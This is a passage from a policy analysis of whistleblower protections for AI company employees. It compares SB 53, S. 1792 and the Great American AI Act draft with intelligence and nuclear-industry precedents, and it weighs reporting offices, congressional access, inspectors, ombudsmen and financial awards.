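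Government work narrows these differences for some employees. Engineers on classified contracts already owe secrecy to both the company and the government. Bullock also describes a 2026 executive order calling for a voluntary, NSA-led programme to test the offensive cyber abilities of frontier models before release. An NSA employee who thought these tests were careless could complain to an inspector general, and could use the urgent-concern procedure if the testing counted as an intelligence activity. A company engineer who helped with the same tests without working under a government contract might have to rely on SB 53.

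A government-run AI project would go much further, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it is unclear how well existing law would protect its workers. Contractors could report a "substantial and specific danger" under a 2013 law, but might struggle to prove one because experts disagree so widely about AI risk. As with today's government contracts, their protection could also depend on which agency ran the project.

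Nuclear power may be a closer precedent than intelligence, although this too is analysis and not a claim from the sources. Congress gave nuclear industry workers their own whistleblower law in 1978, according to National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025). Many of these workers are employed by private companies and know technical details that would be dangerous to publish. Their warnings reach the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can order a reactor to shut down. The comparison is weaker on technical judgement, because nuclear engineers agree much more about what makes a reactor unsafe than AI researchers do about what makes a model unsafe.

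### Five intelligence failures and the AI laws

The table compares five failures of the intelligence system with SB 53 and two federal proposals. The ratings are an analysis of the measures, not the findings of any one source.

| Failure in the intelligence system | SB 53 | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition, as in the 2019 Ukraine complaint | Repeats it: high threshold, and only some employees may report dangers that break no law | Mostly avoids it: any substantial and specific danger, but only if the company failed to respond appropriately | Unclear: may cover only breaches of federal law |
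| Accused official as gatekeeper, as in the Gabbard complaint | Avoids it: employees can go straight to the state | Avoids it: employees can go straight to a regulator or Congress | Unclear: depends on whether civil service rules on recipients apply |
| Step without a deadline, as with the DNI's security guidance | Repeats it: the Attorney General has no deadline for acting on a warning | Repeats it for warnings, but avoids it for retaliation claims | Unclear |
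| Exposed identity, as after the Ukraine complaint | Repeats it in part: an anonymous company process, but no express ban on unmasking its users | Repeats it: recipients have no duty to keep a name secret | Unclear |
| Non-binding remedy, as with external review panels | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |

All three AI measures require the employer to obey the final decision, which corrects the intelligence system's worst failure for someone who has already suffered reprisal. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists much the same remedies as S. 1792.

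The Great American AI Act draft is harder to rate on its definition. Bullock reads it as protecting only people who report a violation of federal law, and the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the section the same way. Bullock calls this limit a serious defect because California and other states already protect such reports. A court might still read the draft more broadly because of the civil service rules it borrows, but a company could cite the sponsor's own summary against that reading. Bullock reports that Trahan's office has signalled it may be willing to fix the problem.

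AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) recommends deleting the words "failure to appropriately respond" from S. 1792 because they could make employees prove both the danger and the company's poor response to it, and would give employers a ready-made defence. AIWI also recommends adding violations of state AI law to the bill's coverage, since states are passing such laws faster than Congress.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 limited who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Some of the law's protection also depends on what companies promise in their own safety frameworks. *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) had warned California's working group against protecting reports of danger only when a company had violated its own policies, because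 companies would then have a reason to adopt weak policies. SB 53 does not go that far, but its rules for employees outside the safety team create a milder form of the same incentive.

The Project On Government Oversight wants Congress to treat deliberately exposing an intelligence whistleblower's identity as reprisal, and to let the whistleblower sue. Ganz and Koch propose that AI law also protect people whom employers mistake for whistleblowers. That would help an engineer whose manager punishes them for an anonymous report someone else wrote.

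S. 1792 would protect an employee who sends a warning but would not set up an office to receive it. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 version of that bill would have created a confidential channel for any member of the public to report an AI incident to the Commerce Department. But it left out the whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act draft, so an employee could have lost their job for using the channel.

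### A recipient with technical staff

LawAI recommends that any federal AI whistleblower law create a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated office. Bullock and Arnold argue that companies would then know that the government was handling their secrets securely, whistleblowers would have more assurance that someone would use their information, and officials could respond faster. They expect that without such an office, no one in government would have clear responsibility for assessing a warning and passing it to people who could act.

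The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department is an obvious candidate to receive AI employees' warnings, and the Great American AI Act draft would strengthen it. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The office's summary does not list handling employees' warnings among the center's responsibilities.

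S. 1792 deliberately avoids designating a single office to receive disclosures. Bullock said on the podcast that creating an office would require the government to do something, and would raise the disputed question of which part of government should regulate AI. This may have made the bill easier to support, but employees have to guess who will understand their evidence.

A designated office becomes riskier if employees are protected only when they report to it, an option that LawAI suggests for companies worried about their trade secrets. A single official could then obstruct every warning, much as a DNI can by giving no security guidance. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the center's director, and Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Employees would be safer if the law also protected reports to other recipients.

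The office would need enough staff to sort good reports from bad ones. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sift them. That is roughly 500 to 830 tips per employee. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips because the industry is smaller, but each could take longer to assess.

### Direct access to Congress

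S. 1792 would let AI employees take complaints to any member or committee of Congress. The Project On Government Oversight wants to let intelligence employees take theirs to any committee with jurisdiction over the subject, not just the intelligence committees. An official accused of wrongdoing could not stop such a complaint from reaching the committee.

The main drawback of letting employees take warnings to any member of Congress is a greater risk of leaks. Congress has 535 voting members, and most of their offices have no secure process for handling model weights or details of a security flaw. A member might also use an unverified complaint to embarrass a company or a political opponent. One compromise would protect warnings to any member but allow employees to give the most dangerous technical details only to designated committees or to the technical office. This would preserve direct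 access to Congress while limiting the harm from a careless disclosure, though no source proposes exactly this rule.

### An inspector inside each company

None of these authors proposes giving every AI company a full equivalent of an inspector general, with a legal right to see records and a duty to report disputes to the government. Some suggest parts of one, such as the board-run reporting channel that Ganz and Koch recommend. The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors, who would send their findings to the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

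An inspector paid by the company may not want to cause trouble. Bullock makes this criticism of Illinois's new AI auditing law, under which companies choose and pay their auditors. Market pressure will reward auditors who give their customers the least trouble. The draft Great American AI Act would let the government revoke an auditor's licence for a serious failure of independence. A similar power over inspectors would help, though even an intelligence agency's inspector general can be accused of retaliation, as George Ellard was.

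An internal inspector could also weaken trust among colleagues. Safety engineers often need to discuss half-formed worries, and they might write fewer of them down if an inspector could send the notes to the government. The law could reduce this effect by limiting the inspector's reports to serious dangers the company had failed to address, but employees would still have to trust the inspector's judgement.

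A dissent panel would be a smaller step. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where employees who disagree with a safety decision can take it to three reviewers. The reviewers should have technical expertise and work outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can stay anonymous by sending a surrogate to argue the case, and can appeal if the panel rejects it. Most official dissent channels only make sure that leaders hear an objection, but this panel is meant to resolve it.

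A panel like this would suit disputes over whether a model is safe to release, which, under OpenAI's current policy, go to a review rather than a formal investigation. It would cost less than an inspector and would examine the substance of the warning. But a surrogate cannot conceal the employee's identity if only a few people know about the danger, and the reviewers would still depend on the company for their jobs. The panel would also have to decide before the release date or have the power to delay the release.

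### An outside ombudsman

An ombudsman is an independent person who hears complaints and tries to resolve them, usually without the power to order anything. The signatories of the 2024 right-to-warn letter asked for something similar. Beri and Baker recommend an advisory body that would help employees work out whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken the rules. They think this help matters because whistleblowers are often under severe stress and may make poor decisions.

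AIWI already runs a limited version called Third Opinion. As Ganz and Koch describe it, insiders can put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. This protects the company's secrets, but experts who cannot see the test results can only answer hypothetically. An ombudsman with access to the results would be more useful, but giving another person access would also increase the risk of a leak.

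Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 names a private ombudsman as a recipient of protected disclosures. A company could therefore try to punish an employee for sharing confidential details with one. If lawmakers want employees to seek an ombudsman's advice before they report, they need to protect those disclosures too.

### Financial awards

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects because of their information. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, perhaps with a higher percentage, because AI employees may give up very large salaries. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that people will remain silent under California's law unless they have a way to recover what they lose by speaking up.

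An award's value depends on the size of the penalty. SB 53's civil penalties go up to $1 million per violation, so an SEC-style award on the maximum penalty would be between $100,000 and $300,000. A researcher who earns $400,000 a year and has $1.2 million in vested shares could lose much more than that. The Great American AI Act draft allows penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaches of its transparency rules. The maximum penalty for a 30-day violation would be $30 million, and the award would be between $3 million and $9 million. S. 1792 has no civil penalties from which to fund an award.

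Awards based on penalties have a more basic limit for AI because a company that has broken no law pays no penalty, so an employee who reports a lawful but serious danger would receive nothing. Such a scheme would reward an employee for finding a missing document but not for discovering that a model could help make a pathogen. Lawmakers could pay a fixed sum for warnings of lawful dangers, but someone would have to decide which predictions of disaster deserved it.

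Large awards could also attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. Companies would have less reason to obey the law if they expected fines either way, but a competent office could prevent this by rejecting false claims. Their answer depends on the office having enough staff, and it leaves out the time an innocent company spends responding to an investigation.

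Money could also displace moral motives, which Beri and Baker found in at least 87 percent of their cases. They report that experiments on whether this happens have had conflicting results. Their own sample cannot settle the question, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

Awards might also tempt employees to skip a manager who would have fixed the problem the same day. The SEC reduces this risk by treating a whistleblower's tip as if it arrived on the date of their internal report, provided they come to the agency within 120 days of that report. An AI scheme could use the same rule, with an exception for urgent dangers.

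Rozenshtein warned on the podcast that any of these designs could leave the public learning less, because companies that fear whistleblowers might hire fewer people, screen applicants for loyalty or share information with smaller groups. Bullock answered that AI companies did not seem worried enough to do this, since they had hardly opposed S. 1792. But that bill only bans retaliation. Multimillion-dollar awards, or an inspector with access to every file, would give companies a stronger reason to restrict what their staff can see. Companies would probably react less strongly to a technical office that receives reports, because they would have some assurance about who was reading their secrets.
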